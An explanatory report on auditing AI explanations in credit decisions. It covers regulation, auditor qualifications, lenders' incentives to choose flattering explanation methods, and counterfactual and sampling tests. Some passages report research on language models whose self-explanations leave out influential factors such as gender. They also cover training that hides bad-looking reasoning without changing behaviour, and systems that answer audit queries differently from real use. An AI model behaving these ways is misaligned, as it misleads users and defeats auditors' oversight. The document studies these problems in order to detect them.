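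Canada's rules for banks and insurers cover AI more directly. *Guideline E-23* (2025), from the country's financial supervisor, OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and includes AI methods in its definition of a model. A model reviewer examines the model's inputs, assumptions, method and performance, and the institution must keep the review appropriately independent. Senior management must provide staff with the right skills, particularly for new technologies such as AI. A team proposing an AI model should consider how explainable it must be for its intended use, and whether a black-box model needs other controls. OSFI added guidance on explainability after institutions asked for more.

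Setting the required level of explainability in advance gives the reviewer a standard to check the finished model against, and makes it harder for developers to declare whatever they have built explainable enough. But a team could specify that every customer must receive four clear reasons, and the model could meet that specification even if all four reasons were wrong.

### What internal auditors can do with explanation tools

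Companies often describe their controls as three lines. The first line is the business that builds or uses the model, the second is risk management and compliance, and the third is internal audit. The American guidance generally expects internal auditors to evaluate whether validation is rigorous, not to repeat it. In a large bank, an internal auditor may therefore only need to establish that a competent validator tested the explanations, but many other companies have no validators.

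*Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, by Damen, Wiersma and colleagues at the consulting firm Protiviti, argues that internal auditors can use explanation tools themselves. It gives a qualified answer on whether these tools can help a company comply with the Act and help auditors verify compliance. A tool can show an auditor which inputs drove a decision and reveal possible bias. If the company has no explanations, the auditor can add LIME or SHAP to the system during the review, in effect doing the work of the second line (risk and compliance) as well as the third (internal audit).

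They attach several conditions:

- Experts must help choose the method, interpret the results and decide how to communicate them.
- The explanation must suit the system's purpose and its users' level of understanding, and the company must train those users.
- Users need to see how accurate and stable the model is, along with the explanation.
- The auditor needs policies, documentation and logs to show that the controls worked over a period of time.

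They acknowledge the main weaknesses of these tools, including disagreement between methods, and think internal auditors will probably need outside expertise to add one of them. Their firm would benefit if auditors believed this, but the experiments on data scientists suggest that it is true.

Their example shows why the condition about accuracy matters. They trained a model to predict which loans would go bad, and it correctly classified 74% of 200 test loans. For one applicant, LIME attributed an 82% predicted risk mainly to a low checking balance and young age, which sounds reasonable. But in their results table, 165 of the 200 loans were good, so calling every loan good would have been right 82.5% of the time. (The table's rows and columns may be swapped, since about 70% of the loans in the full dataset are good. The figure would then be 70.5%, still close to the model's 74%.) An auditor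 could work this out from the results table, but not from the LIME chart.

Damen and colleagues want the auditor to determine whether explanations are "understandable and accurate", but most of the steps they recommend would establish only that explanations are understandable. Reviewing policies, interviewing users and reading logs can show that a company has explanations and that staff understand them. Adding a second explanation tool provides some check on accuracy, but if the two tools disagree, the auditor can't tell which is right.

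### Standards and certificates for AI auditors

A company can also hire an outside firm to certify it. The main international standard for this, ISO/IEC 42001, covers an organisation's AI management system, which is its policies and procedures for AI. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the firms that issue the certificates. ISO (2025) says these auditors need specialised knowledge and clear rules for their assessments. BSI, the British standards body, adds that this certification market is new, which is one reason to set specific competence criteria (*BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025).

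The standard covers generic and specific technical competence, according to a summary of the ISO text. The contents list of ISO's final draft includes sections on how auditors demonstrate their knowledge, how certification firms use external technical experts, and how much time an audit takes, but no heading mentions explanations. More importantly, the certificate concerns the organisation's procedures. A company could have an excellent procedure for reviewing explanations and still use software that ranks the wrong inputs first, so the certificate isn't evidence that a particular refusal letter is accurate.

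ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers individual auditors an exam-based qualification called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* lists 90 questions, with 33% on governance and risk, 46% on AI operations and 21% on auditing tools and techniques. At launch, ISACA opened the exam to people who already held a qualification in IT audit, internal audit or public accounting, though it has since changed the entry rules. The exam is therefore a fair indication of what a conventional auditor who moves into AI has to learn.

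The exam outline also lists 23 tasks, such as evaluating vendors, data governance, and the design and effectiveness of controls. None of them mentions explanations. The closest is evaluating whether algorithms and models fit the organisation's objectives, policies and procedures. The outline's topics include testing techniques for AI, so candidates may well get a question about explanation methods. But a candidate could know that SHAP can mislead without being able to find a misleading chart. To test that ability, an exam would have to give candidates a model and a false explanation.

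Studies of working auditors don't measure this skill either. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) catalogued 390 tools for AI audits and interviewed 35 people at 24 organisations who build such tools or carry out audits. The interviewees came from law, journalism, advocacy and policy as well as engineering. The interviews covered the tools they used and the obstacles they faced. Of the 27 interviews, 22 were in North America and 5 in Europe, where the legal duties to explain are broadest. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and those contacts' recommendations, which favours people already active in AI auditing.

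*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) surveyed people about audits of robustness, which is how well a model copes with unusual or hostile inputs. The researchers invited 1,720 people and received 143 responses, about 8%. Respondents needed experience of AI and related work, such as model evaluation. Both studies therefore probably missed the people whose abilities are most in doubt, such as a compliance officer who sees one AI system a year.

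### Relying on a specialist

Financial auditors have dealt with a similar gap for decades. A company's accounts may depend on the cost of future pensions or the size of an oil field, which few accountants can estimate. Under International Standard on Auditing 620, an auditor may use an expert's work but remains solely responsible for the audit opinion. The auditor must evaluate the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, and understand the field well enough to define the task and judge the result. The auditor also checks whether the findings are reasonable and consistent with other evidence, and examines the data, assumptions and methods behind them. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard AS 1210 has similar requirements for specialists whom the auditor hires from outside. Separate rules cover specialists who work for the company under audit,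 whose work is more like a vendor's report on its own explanations.

The German ISION ruling requires roughly the same of company directors who take expert advice. The table compares a typical case in financial auditing with a data scientist's report on whether a lender's explanations are faithful.

| What the auditor assesses | Actuary's estimate of pension costs | Data scientist's report on explanations |
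|---|---|---|
| Competence | Professional exams, and a body that can discipline members | Degrees and past work, but no licence for this kind of testing |
| Objectivity | Ties to the company | Ties to the lender or the software vendor |
| Data | Staff and payroll records | The decision log, and proof that the tests used the live model |
| Methods | Established calculations, with assumptions the auditor can compare with outside figures | Several measures of faithfulness, with no agreed way to choose |
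| Later confirmation | The pensions the company eventually pays | Usually none, because nobody knows the model's true reasons |

The analogy holds well for objectivity and data. An auditor can ask who paid the data scientist, or check that the applications in the report match those in the lender's files, without knowing machine learning. The analogy is weaker for competence, though references and earlier reports can partly make up for this.

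It fails mainly on methods. Suppose a company owes €1 million in pensions in 20 years. At an interest rate of 4%, the debt is worth about €456,000 today, and at 3.5% about €503,000. Two actuaries could therefore differ by 10%, but the auditor can see why and compare both rates with what bonds pay. An auditor can likewise ask a data scientist why they chose one measure of faithfulness over another. However, the auditor has no equivalent of bond rates to compare the answer with, and reasonable measures can give the same explanations quite different scores.

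The problem is smaller when the specialist doesn't have to measure faithfulness in general. The expert the Vienna court appointed could propose a simple yes-or-no check of whether a points formula reproduces other customers' scores.

Auditors also have rules about what they may certify. Damen and colleagues suggest that AI auditors structure their work around ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial accounts. It requires suitable criteria, which must, among other things, allow different practitioners to reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. The claim that an AI system's explanations are faithful doesn't currently pass that test for most complex models, so a strict auditor would have to decline to give assurance on it.

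The same auditor could give assurance on a narrower claim, such as that each letter lists the four inputs that contributed most to the refusal according to SHAP. They could also confirm that the lender has a written explanation on file for every refusal. This claim is the easiest to audit, but it could be true even if every explanation were wrong.

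## What explanation rules reward

If a company knows that auditors will check for a written explanation of every refusal, it will make sure each refusal has one. Auditors can usually also tell whether an explanation is readable and gives acceptable reasons, so the company benefits from improving those qualities too. Improving faithfulness takes testing, and the company gets no credit for it if nobody outside checks. Faithfulness may even hurt the company, because if the model relies on something embarrassing, a faithful explanation has to mention it.

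### A lender with four methods to choose from

Suppose a lender's model relies heavily on postcode. The lender tries four published explanation methods on the same 1,000 past refusals, and they give different explanations, as such methods often do. Each refusal letter that gives postcode as a reason costs the lender an average of €40 in complaints and legal advice (all figures here are invented).

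| Method | Letters that name postcode | Letters that customers find clear | Cost of complaints | Refusals reversed after improving the named inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 88% | €16,000 | 14% |
| B | 250 | 90% | €10,000 | 9% |
| C | 120 | 93% | €4,800 | 6% |
| D | 30 | 96% | €1,200 | 3% |

The last column is a rough test of faithfulness, and method A does best on it. But the lender doesn't have to calculate that column, and method D does best on all the others. An auditor who reads D's letters will find one for every refusal. Nearly all of them are clear, and only 3% raise an awkward question.

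This can happen without anyone at the lender being dishonest. A compliance officer might read a sample of letters from each method and choose the method whose reasons make the most sense. The officer would be judging plausibility, and could truthfully tell an auditor that the lender uses a well-known method.

D's letters look good partly because they are unfaithful. The model uses postcode, so a method that rarely mentions it is probably missing something. If the model ignored postcode, choosing the method that mentions it least would do little harm. The incentive to choose that method is therefore worst when the model has a problem that the explanations should reveal.

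A penalty for false reasons could change the lender's choice. Let g be what the lender saves by using D instead of A, F the cost if someone discovers that D's letters are false, and q the chance of that discovery. A lender that cares only about money will choose A if

q × F > g.

Here g is €14,800. If the fine F is €200,000, the chance of discovery q has to exceed 7.4% for the expected fine to be larger than g. When auditors only read the letters, q is close to zero, so doubling the fine has little effect and occasional testing would do more.

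Training can create a similar problem in language models, because penalising reasoning that looks bad can clean up the text without changing the behaviour.

### Choices that don't require a lie

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish two settings. When developers use an explanation to fix their own model, everyone wants it to be right. When a bank explains a refusal to someone who may challenge it, the bank would rather give an explanation that is hard to contest. They argue that the bank can do this without tampering with anything, because it controls several choices that have no single correct answer:

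- **The method.** They explained one person's result from an income model with 12 inputs in four ways. One version of SHAP gave the first input a large share of the credit, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth input highest.
- **The settings.** Besides the width that LIME uses, the bank can choose how counterfactual software measures closeness.
- **The model.** On a diabetes dataset, two types of model made the same prediction 94% of the time, but their SHAP charts could differ even for a person on whom they agreed. A bank with several equally accurate models could pick the one with the most convenient explanations.
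- **The comparison group.** In an artificial example, comparing a person with their own group instead of the whole population moved almost all the credit from one input to another.

The choice of comparison group could completely hide the lender's use of postcode. If SHAP compares an applicant only with people who have the same postcode, postcode never varies, so its score is zero. The chart would be accurate for that comparison, but it wouldn't show the applicant whether the lender used postcode.

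Counterfactuals offer even more choice. Bordt and colleagues used a common type of model on the German Credit data and found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. A bank could truthfully tell an applicant that €10,000 more income would have secured the loan, and leave out that a different postcode would have too.

An examiner must be able to query the model to check its explanations. Bordt and colleagues argue that the explanations are then redundant, since the examiner can look for discrimination directly. This is good advice for finding discrimination but less helpful for enforcing Regulation B, which requires the letter itself to be accurate, so someone still has to compare the letter with the model.

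The interests of banks and applicants partly overlap. A bank loses money when its model refuses people who would have repaid, so its developers want to know what the model is really doing. They may use one explanation method to find out and another to write customers' letters. An auditor who learns of this should ask why the methods differ.

A lender that does test for faithfulness can still choose the test. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the measures are easy to illustrate. *Sufficiency* asks how much of the model's score remains when it sees only the inputs that the explanation names. *Comprehensiveness*, a kind of deletion test, asks how far the score falls without them. Suppose the model puts an applicant's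 risk of default at 45%:

| Explanation | Risk using only the named input | Risk without the named input |
|---|---|---|
| Short employment | 25% | 35% |
| Postcode | 20% | 30% |

Employment is the better explanation by sufficiency, because it preserves more of the 45% risk on its own. Removing postcode lowers the risk by 15 points, while removing employment lowers it by 10, so postcode is better by comprehensiveness. A lender that ran both tests could report only the one that favours employment.

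Shanklin and colleagues think faithfulness still has meaning despite this, but that the word leaves open exactly what an explanation claims about the model. They think the explanation's purpose can help settle that. They apply this idea to a procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo, an American bank, which compares each refused applicant with an approved "reference" profile and divides the difference in score among groups of inputs. An auditor can then ask why that reference profile is right for a refusal letter. It would help if the lender answered before seeing the results.

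### When the regulator chooses what to explain

The lender in the example gains because it chooses its own explanation. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) analyses what happens when the regulator chooses instead. In the paper's model, a lender builds a credit score and a regulator with different priorities oversees it. The score is too complex for the regulator to examine in full, so the regulator sees only a summary, the weighted sum of a few inputs that best fits the score. The regulator can require those weights to take particular values.

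The lender's best response is to give the summarised inputs the weights the regulator demands and set the rest of the model however it likes. Regulation therefore changes only the part of the model that the regulator sees.

The regulator could avoid this by allowing only models simple enough to see in full. Write L for the lender's preferred model and R for the regulator's, and let U(h) be the average squared part of any model h that the summary misses. If both options use the same inputs, a complex model with a regulated summary is better for the regulator when

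U(L − R) < U(R).

The left side is the disagreement that the summary misses, and the right side is the useful information that a simple model omits. Suppose the summary covers past defaults but not whether the applicant can borrow against their home. The lender would give home borrowing a weight of +5, and the regulator would prefer +3. If the inputs are unrelated and don't interact, the regulator must choose between the lender's +5 and a simple model's zero. The lender's complex model is better because +5 is closer to +3 than zero is. If the regulator preferred −3, zero would be closer and the simple model would be better.

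In the special case where the lender and regulator agree about each person's risk but care about different groups of people, a sufficiently flexible model suits both, and forcing it to be simple only does harm.

A regulator can do better still by choosing what the summary covers. Blattner and colleagues prove that it should cover the inputs that best capture the disagreement, whereas many explanation tools try to capture as much of the model's general behaviour as possible. For a regulator worried about racial gaps, the inputs to cover are those that best predict a person's race, even if they contribute little to the score. In the earlier example, the regulator should ask about home borrowing.

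The test used credit files, with 518 inputs, for about 300,000 people who opened a credit card in 2012. Race and ethnicity were inferred from names and addresses. The gap in the table is the approval rate for white applicants minus the rate for minority applicants when the lender approves anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying. The prediction error is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of repayment and the actual outcome.

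| Model | Approval gap | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, unregulated | 4.55 points | 0.0934 |
| Five inputs, lender's choice of weights | 1.79 points | 0.1103 |
| Five inputs, regulator's choice of weights | 1.00 point | 0.1142 |
| Complex, with a general summary | 0.87 points | 0.1025 |
| Complex, with a summary aimed at racial gaps | 0.04 points | 0.1031 |

The complex models with regulated summaries had smaller gaps and predicted better than either simple model. However, a model with five inputs is very simple, and a lender's scorecard with 40 inputs might lose much less accuracy. In the last row, the average predicted chance of repayment still differed between the groups by 4 percentage points, so the approval gap could return at a different cutoff.

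These are simulations on real files, and no lender was responding to an actual rule. The analysis also assumes that the summary is true. The regulator picks the inputs, and the weights come from the actual output of the lender's model, so the lender can't substitute a more flattering method. The result supports explanations that a regulator designs and somebody calculates honestly, and a lender's own refusal letter offers much less than that.

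### More explanation is not always better

Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, ask how much explanation a regulator should demand. Two companies compete for customers on price, quality and explanations. A customer's benefit from one of them, apart from a fixed amount, is

θq − p − t(1 − ξ)|x − e|.

Here q is quality, θ is how much the customer values it, and p is the price. The level of explanation, ξ, runs from 0 for none to 1 for a full account. A lender that explains six of the eight factors in a decision has a higher ξ than one that explains two. The distance |x − e| measures how badly the company's type of explanation suits the customer, and t is how much this mismatch matters. Explanations cost the companies nothing to produce.

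Full explanation can still leave everyone worse off. If the companies use different explanation methods and customers choose mainly by explanation, each company can charge more to the customers its method suits. In equilibrium, each earns t(1 − ξ)/2 per customer in the market, minus what it spends on quality, where ξ is the share of each decision that is explained. If t is €200 and each company spends €1.50 per customer on quality, a company makes €48.50 per customer when half of each decision is explained and €8.50 when 90% is. At 100%, the companies differ to customers only in quality and price, so competition drives the price to zero and each loses €1.50 per customer. Both then leave the market, and customers have no product.

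The paper's title suggests a stronger case against regulation than the results support. A mandate was generally at least as good for society as a voluntary scheme, provided the regulator set the right level, and it was the best policy for giving different groups equally full explanations. The mandate added nothing when customers cared mainly about quality. In the market where customers chose by explanation, unregulated companies withheld some information even though sharing it was free.

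The larger limitation for an auditor is that Mohammadi and colleagues model the amount of explanation, not its faithfulness. In their model, a convincing false explanation would please customers as much as a true one. Every customer also buys from one of the companies, so nobody is refused or needs grounds to contest a refusal. The model gives reason to doubt that longer explanations are always better, but it can't show whether a duty to give accurate reasons is worthwhile.

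### The legal critics

Several legal scholars think explanation duties already encourage compliance on paper. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, writes that technical explanations can create a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally meet transparency requirements without any real effect. A list of weights satisfies the rule, but a borrower who was refused a loan can't do anything with it. Górski cites studies in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of tools such as LIME. These studies are evidence that the explanations are hard to use, but not that companies exploit this.

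Górski would instead require a justification that sets out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument connecting them to the decision. Górski compares this to what judges do, since they have to give reasons that support their rulings but don't have to describe what went through their minds. A caseworker could check such a justification without knowing any machine learning.

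A justification can be sound and still hide the real cause of a decision, such as an applicant's postcode. This matters less with judges, because an appeal court can decide whether the stated reasons support the ruling. But a claim of direct discrimination against a bank depends on why it refused the applicant, so a good argument for the refusal isn't enough to answer the claim. Replacing explanations with justifications would give companies even more reason to write well without giving them any more reason to be accurate.

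*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) calls explanation rights reassuring but misleading. Legal explanations presuppose intelligible causes and reasons that justify the result, and the paper argues that most modern machine-learning systems can't meaningfully provide either. It accepts that explanations may help with auditing but considers them an insufficient legal basis for accountability. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) is less dismissive, finding innovative potential in Article 86 of the AI Act but also weaknesses in enforceability and accountability.

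Fresz and colleagues reviewed European law and concluded that each area of law calls for different properties in an explanation, and that current methods don't fully meet these requirements, especially on correctness and estimates of confidence. A company that can't buy a method with every property is likely to settle for one with the properties that someone checks.

### What a duty to explain can still achieve

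Legislators continue to pass laws that require explanations. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a Colorado law will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027. The case for such laws doesn't depend on every explanation being faithful.

A duty to explain can give people a claim they would otherwise lack. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 1. Why (not)?* welcomes the change in the AI Act from a right to request an explanation, which a company could refuse or ignore, to a right to obtain one. Its sequel, *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024), argues that a meaningful explanation can still be possible when an algorithm is complex. Szot (2025), in *Algorithm in the Structure of Administrative Decision-Making*, connects explainability with the burden of proof and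 an effective remedy against public authorities. An authority that bears the burden of proof can lose by failing to account for its decision, even if the citizen can't prove what the algorithm did.

Some evidence from practice supports these arguments. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the customer who was refused a phone contract could pursue the company because she had a right to an explanation. Górski recounts that officials in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal relied on opaque risk scores that contributed to discrimination. A duty to explain might have exposed the problem earlier, though the scandal doesn't prove this. The right is less useful when the explanation is false. Someone told that they were refused because of short employment may spend months collecting payslips when the real cause was their postcode.

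The duty may also push companies towards models simple enough to check by hand. Górski cites research finding that banks tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough. However, those banks valued readability mainly because it helped them improve their models and supported internal development, so they might have chosen simpler models without any duty to customers. The evidence is stronger that legal duties in general affect what companies do. Górski reports that the law is one of the main reasons financial institutions adopt internal rules on explanations, and that effectiveness mattered more than explanation in a survey about AI in legal work, where there was no such duty.

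Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a lender loses by using a simpler model. The loss was substantial in Blattner and colleagues' simulation, but Mohammadi and colleagues cite the computer scientist Rudin, who argues that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful columns, as credit data usually do. A lender could measure the loss by building both models and comparing their accuracy.

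The oldest argument for explanation rules is that they deter discrimination. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Shanklin and colleagues write that Congress expected this requirement to make lenders less likely to discriminate. They add that it works only if the reasons are faithful. That condition matters more now that a 2026 rule has removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effects, whatever the lender's reasons. Unequal treatment remains illegal, and the reasons for a refusal are often central to proving it.

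A written reason also puts the lender's account on record before any dispute begins. "Insufficient length of employment" is a specific claim, and if a later test shows that employment had no effect on the decision, the letter is evidence against the lender. The CFPB's examinations of car lenders depended on the duty to give reasons, because without it the lenders would have had no stated reasons to validate. The record is least useful when the reasons are vague, so an auditor should insist on specific reasons even before anyone can verify them.

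## Checks that a non-specialist can run or commission

An auditor with query access can run a counterfactual test on a refusal letter without knowing how the model works. Diakopoulos considers black-box access the minimum for auditing a model. An auditor who has only documents can still ask someone with access to run the test.

### A letter that gives income as the reason

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who earns €28,000, and the only reason it gives is insufficient income. The auditor can't test this explanation yet, because no result would clearly contradict it. If the lender's system also refuses the applicant at €35,000, the lender can say that the applicant needed €45,000. So the auditor first asks what income would have been enough, and the lender answers €36,000.

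The auditor then writes down two predictions. If the applicant earned €36,000 and nothing else changed, the system should approve the loan. If the applicant still earned €28,000 but had a different postcode, the system should still refuse, because the letter doesn't mention postcode. Before anyone sees the results, the auditor should get the lender to accept that any factor that can reverse the refusal by itself has more than a small effect. Otherwise, the lender might object that its letter doesn't rule out a small effect of postcode. Diakopoulos points out that a company has less room to dispute an audit's findings if it can't fault the methods.

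| Submission | Income | Postcode | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | €28,000 | Original | Refuse | Refuse |
| Higher income | €36,000 | Original | Approve | Approve |
| Different postcode | €28,000 | Wealthier area | Refuse | Approve |

Resubmitting the original file checks whether the system still makes the same decision. If it doesn't, the lender has probably changed the model or connected the auditor to a different one. In this case the decision is the same, and raising the income has the effect the letter describes, so what the letter says is true. But changing the postcode also reverses the refusal, and the letter doesn't mention it. The case therefore counts as a failure, though an auditor who changed only the income would have passed it.

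An auditor learns more from scores than from decisions. If an applicant scores 48 against a cutoff of 55, a new postcode that adds 6 points removes most of the shortfall but doesn't change the refusal. An auditor who sees only the decision would miss the postcode's effect.

Nobody can test every factor an explanation leaves out. It makes sense to start with the factors the law forbids using and those that could stand in for them. A compliance officer may know these better than an engineer. Each extra factor adds one submission per file.

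### How many files to test

If a share p of all the lender's explanations would fail the test, the chance that n randomly chosen files all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For a failure rate of 5% and 59 files, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A run of 59 passes would therefore be unlikely if the failure rate were 5% or more, and the auditor can report with 95% confidence that it is lower. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 files without a failure. The numbers rise if the auditor wants to allow for some failures:

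| Failures allowed | Files needed to show a rate below 5% | Files needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The auditor has to choose a row before testing any files. An auditor who finds one failure in 59 files and then tests another 34 has given the lender two chances to pass, so the confidence falls below 95%.

With five unmentioned factors, checking 59 files takes 413 submissions. That is far fewer than the 545,000 queries in the earlier calculation for local explanations, because the auditor checks each letter only for the person who received it, not for everyone its rule might cover.

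The auditor must also draw the files at random from the full log, which a spreadsheet can do. If the lender picks them, the percentages are not valid. A rate below 5% may still be too high. A lender that refuses 20,000 people a year could send several hundred misleading letters and still pass the 59-file test fairly often.

### What a pass doesn't cover

A sample of last year's personal loans provides no evidence about business loans, or about next year's loans if the lender updates the model. A random sample can also miss small groups. If every explanation is false for a group that makes up 4% of refusals, a random sample of 59 refusals has about a 9% chance of including nobody from that group. An auditor worried about a particular group should draw a separate sample of 59 from it.

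Changing one input can fail to reveal its effect when other inputs carry the same information. The lender's file may contain the applicant's branch and telephone code as well as the postcode, and the model may infer the area from those. Changing the postcode alone would then have no effect, even though the area affects the decision. Changing all the related fields together avoids this. Changing too few can also create unrealistic applicants, such as a part-time cleaner who earns €200,000.

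A dishonest lender could make its system answer test queries differently from real applications, since copies of old files with one field changed are easy to recognise. Resubmitting the original files catches only a crude version of this trick, because the system could return genuine answers for exact copies and false ones for altered files. To make the tests harder to recognise, a regulator with the necessary legal powers could submit some of them through the ordinary customer website.

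Finally, passing the test doesn't show how the model works internally, since two models can give the same answers by different processes. This matters less for a refusal letter than for a scientific study, because the test measures which facts would have changed the decision, which is mostly what an applicant needs to know.

### Can people predict a model from its explanation?

Researchers have tried a similar test on language models, with people making the predictions. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer questions and explain their answers. The researchers generated up to ten related questions for each explanation. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online piecework, used the explanation to infer how the model would answer each related question.

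For example, GPT-4 said that a BLT, a bacon sandwich, is hard to get in Casablanca because most Moroccans are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it was not.

The workers' predictions matched the models' answers to yes-or-no questions about 80% of the time. How plausible people found an explanation was almost unrelated to how well it predicted the model's answers (a correlation of about 0.02). Checking predictions did expose bad explanations, since the match rate fell from 83% to 38% when the models had to justify answers they had rejected.

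To qualify, the workers had to get at least 9 of 11 exam questions right, and the researchers answered their queries as they worked. Even so, the workers agreed with one another only moderately. Specialists had written the instructions and the prompts that generated the questions. A compliance team could probably make the predictions, but it might have to commission the questions.

The explanations didn't settle about four in ten of the generated yes-or-no questions, and Chen and colleagues left these out of the score. Doing the same in an audit would reward vagueness, because an explanation that implies nothing can't be wrong. An auditor should count unsettled questions separately and ask the company for more specific explanations.

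The 80% also needs a baseline, because someone who knows that lenders dislike debt can predict many refusals without reading any letters. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measures this baseline by having the predictor guess before and after seeing the explanation. If an auditor predicts 75 out of 100 files correctly without the letters and 80 with them, the letters have added only five correct predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two-step design with both people and language models as predictors.

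*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of themselves contained useful predictive information for every model it evaluated. That is good evidence against dismissing such explanations altogether. But explanations can improve predictions on average and still omit the factor an auditor is looking for.

### Finding what a language model leaves out

In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues looked for such omissions. In their opening example, they asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified as a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

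A non-specialist could run this test, but would have to submit each version to the language model many times and compare percentages. If the auditor submitted each version only once, the same candidate would win both times in about 40% of attempts at these rates, and the auditor might conclude that gender made no difference.

The full method extends the idea to every fact in a question. A second language model lists the facts, such as age or experience, and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. Matton and colleagues then measure how much each change shifts the answers and how often the explanations mention that fact. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measurements. It is 1 if the explanations mention facts in proportion to their influence, and negative if they tend to mention less influential facts more often.

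| Model | Questions about social bias | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |

These models are old now, and with only 30 questions of each type, the scores are too imprecise to rank them. GPT-3.5's score of 0.75 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 1. The factors left out of the explanations are more informative. In one medical question, a patient's mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers more than anything else, but its explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always mentioned vital signs, which had much less effect. GPT-3.5 had the best score on the social questions, but its explanations left out the influence of social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. An auditor should therefore ask for the list of omitted factors as well as the score.

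The method needs only query access, but a specialist has to adapt the prompts to each new task and fit a statistical model to pool results across questions. It can also fail when facts are correlated, the same problem as with postcodes and branches. A good result does not carry over to other systems. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found that faithfulness varied with the type of explanation, the model and the task.

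Developers can train models to do better on these tests. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model when a second model could use its reasoning to predict its answer to a changed question. Some of the changes removed a planted cue, such as a user's opinion. After training, the second model detected 87% of cue-driven answers on a set of logic questions, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%.

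The improvement was uneven. Prediction improved by only about 2 points for more general changes to the questions. A combined measure of detection and false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. A vendor could honestly report the larger gain while its model still failed to mention, say, a colleague's note advising against a loan. Auditors should choose some of the factors themselves, without announcing them beforehand.

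In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) treat faithful self-description as a form of consistency between what a model writes about its behaviour and what it does across many inputs. They argue that failures of this consistency are hard or impossible to detect one answer at a time, which also explains why reading a single file reveals so little.

A company can make its explanations consistent with its model by correcting the explanations or by changing the model to match. For example, a lender whose letters give income as the reason for refusal could stop using postcodes, and its letters would become true. That would be a good outcome, but consistency doesn't guarantee one, because a system that refuses everyone over 60 and openly gives age as the reason is also consistent.

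### Other checks compared

Some alternatives need less skill than the counterfactual test, but they answer different questions.

| Check | Skill the auditor needs | Access | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual test | Knowledge of the business, and counting | Queries and a decision log | The stated reasons hold for most people like those sampled |
| Cryptographic proof | Running a checking program | A proof with each explanation | The stated model and method produced it |
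| Readable model | Arithmetic | The full formula and past files | The formula reproduces the decisions |
| AI tool | Enough to recheck some of its work | Whatever its test requires | The same as that test, if the tool ran it properly |
| Outcome audit | Division | Decisions and each person's group | The groups have similar success rates |

### Proof that the stated model produced the explanation

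*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses the risk that a lender uses one model for decisions and another for explanations. The lender first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. With each decision, the lender supplies a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the lender did the calculation correctly with the committed model, but reveals nothing else about the parameters. The customer's software checks the proof.

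Generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it about 0.12 seconds for standard LIME. But the models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the datasets had at most 23 inputs, while some American car lenders use more than a thousand. An auditor would need no special skill to check a proof, but specialists would have to build the system and the lender would have to adopt it.

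The commitment can also cover LIME's settings, so a lender can't adjust them for awkward applicants. This would stop the cheat Le Merrer and Trédan describe, where the provider invents a second model for each person. It could strengthen a counterfactual test too, because matching proofs would show that the auditor and the customers dealt with the same model.

But the proof doesn't show that LIME explains the model correctly. In Blattner and Spiess's tests on complex credit models, LIME's reasons were barely better than random ones, and a proof would certify those reasons too. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that a lender could train a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations. Preventing that would require a further proof about how the model was trained.

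### Models simple enough to read

Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use readable models for important decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones. If a lender awards 21 points for income, 15 for debts and 12 for employment, anyone can add them up to 48 and see that the applicant missed the cutoff of 55, without needing a separate method to approximate the model.

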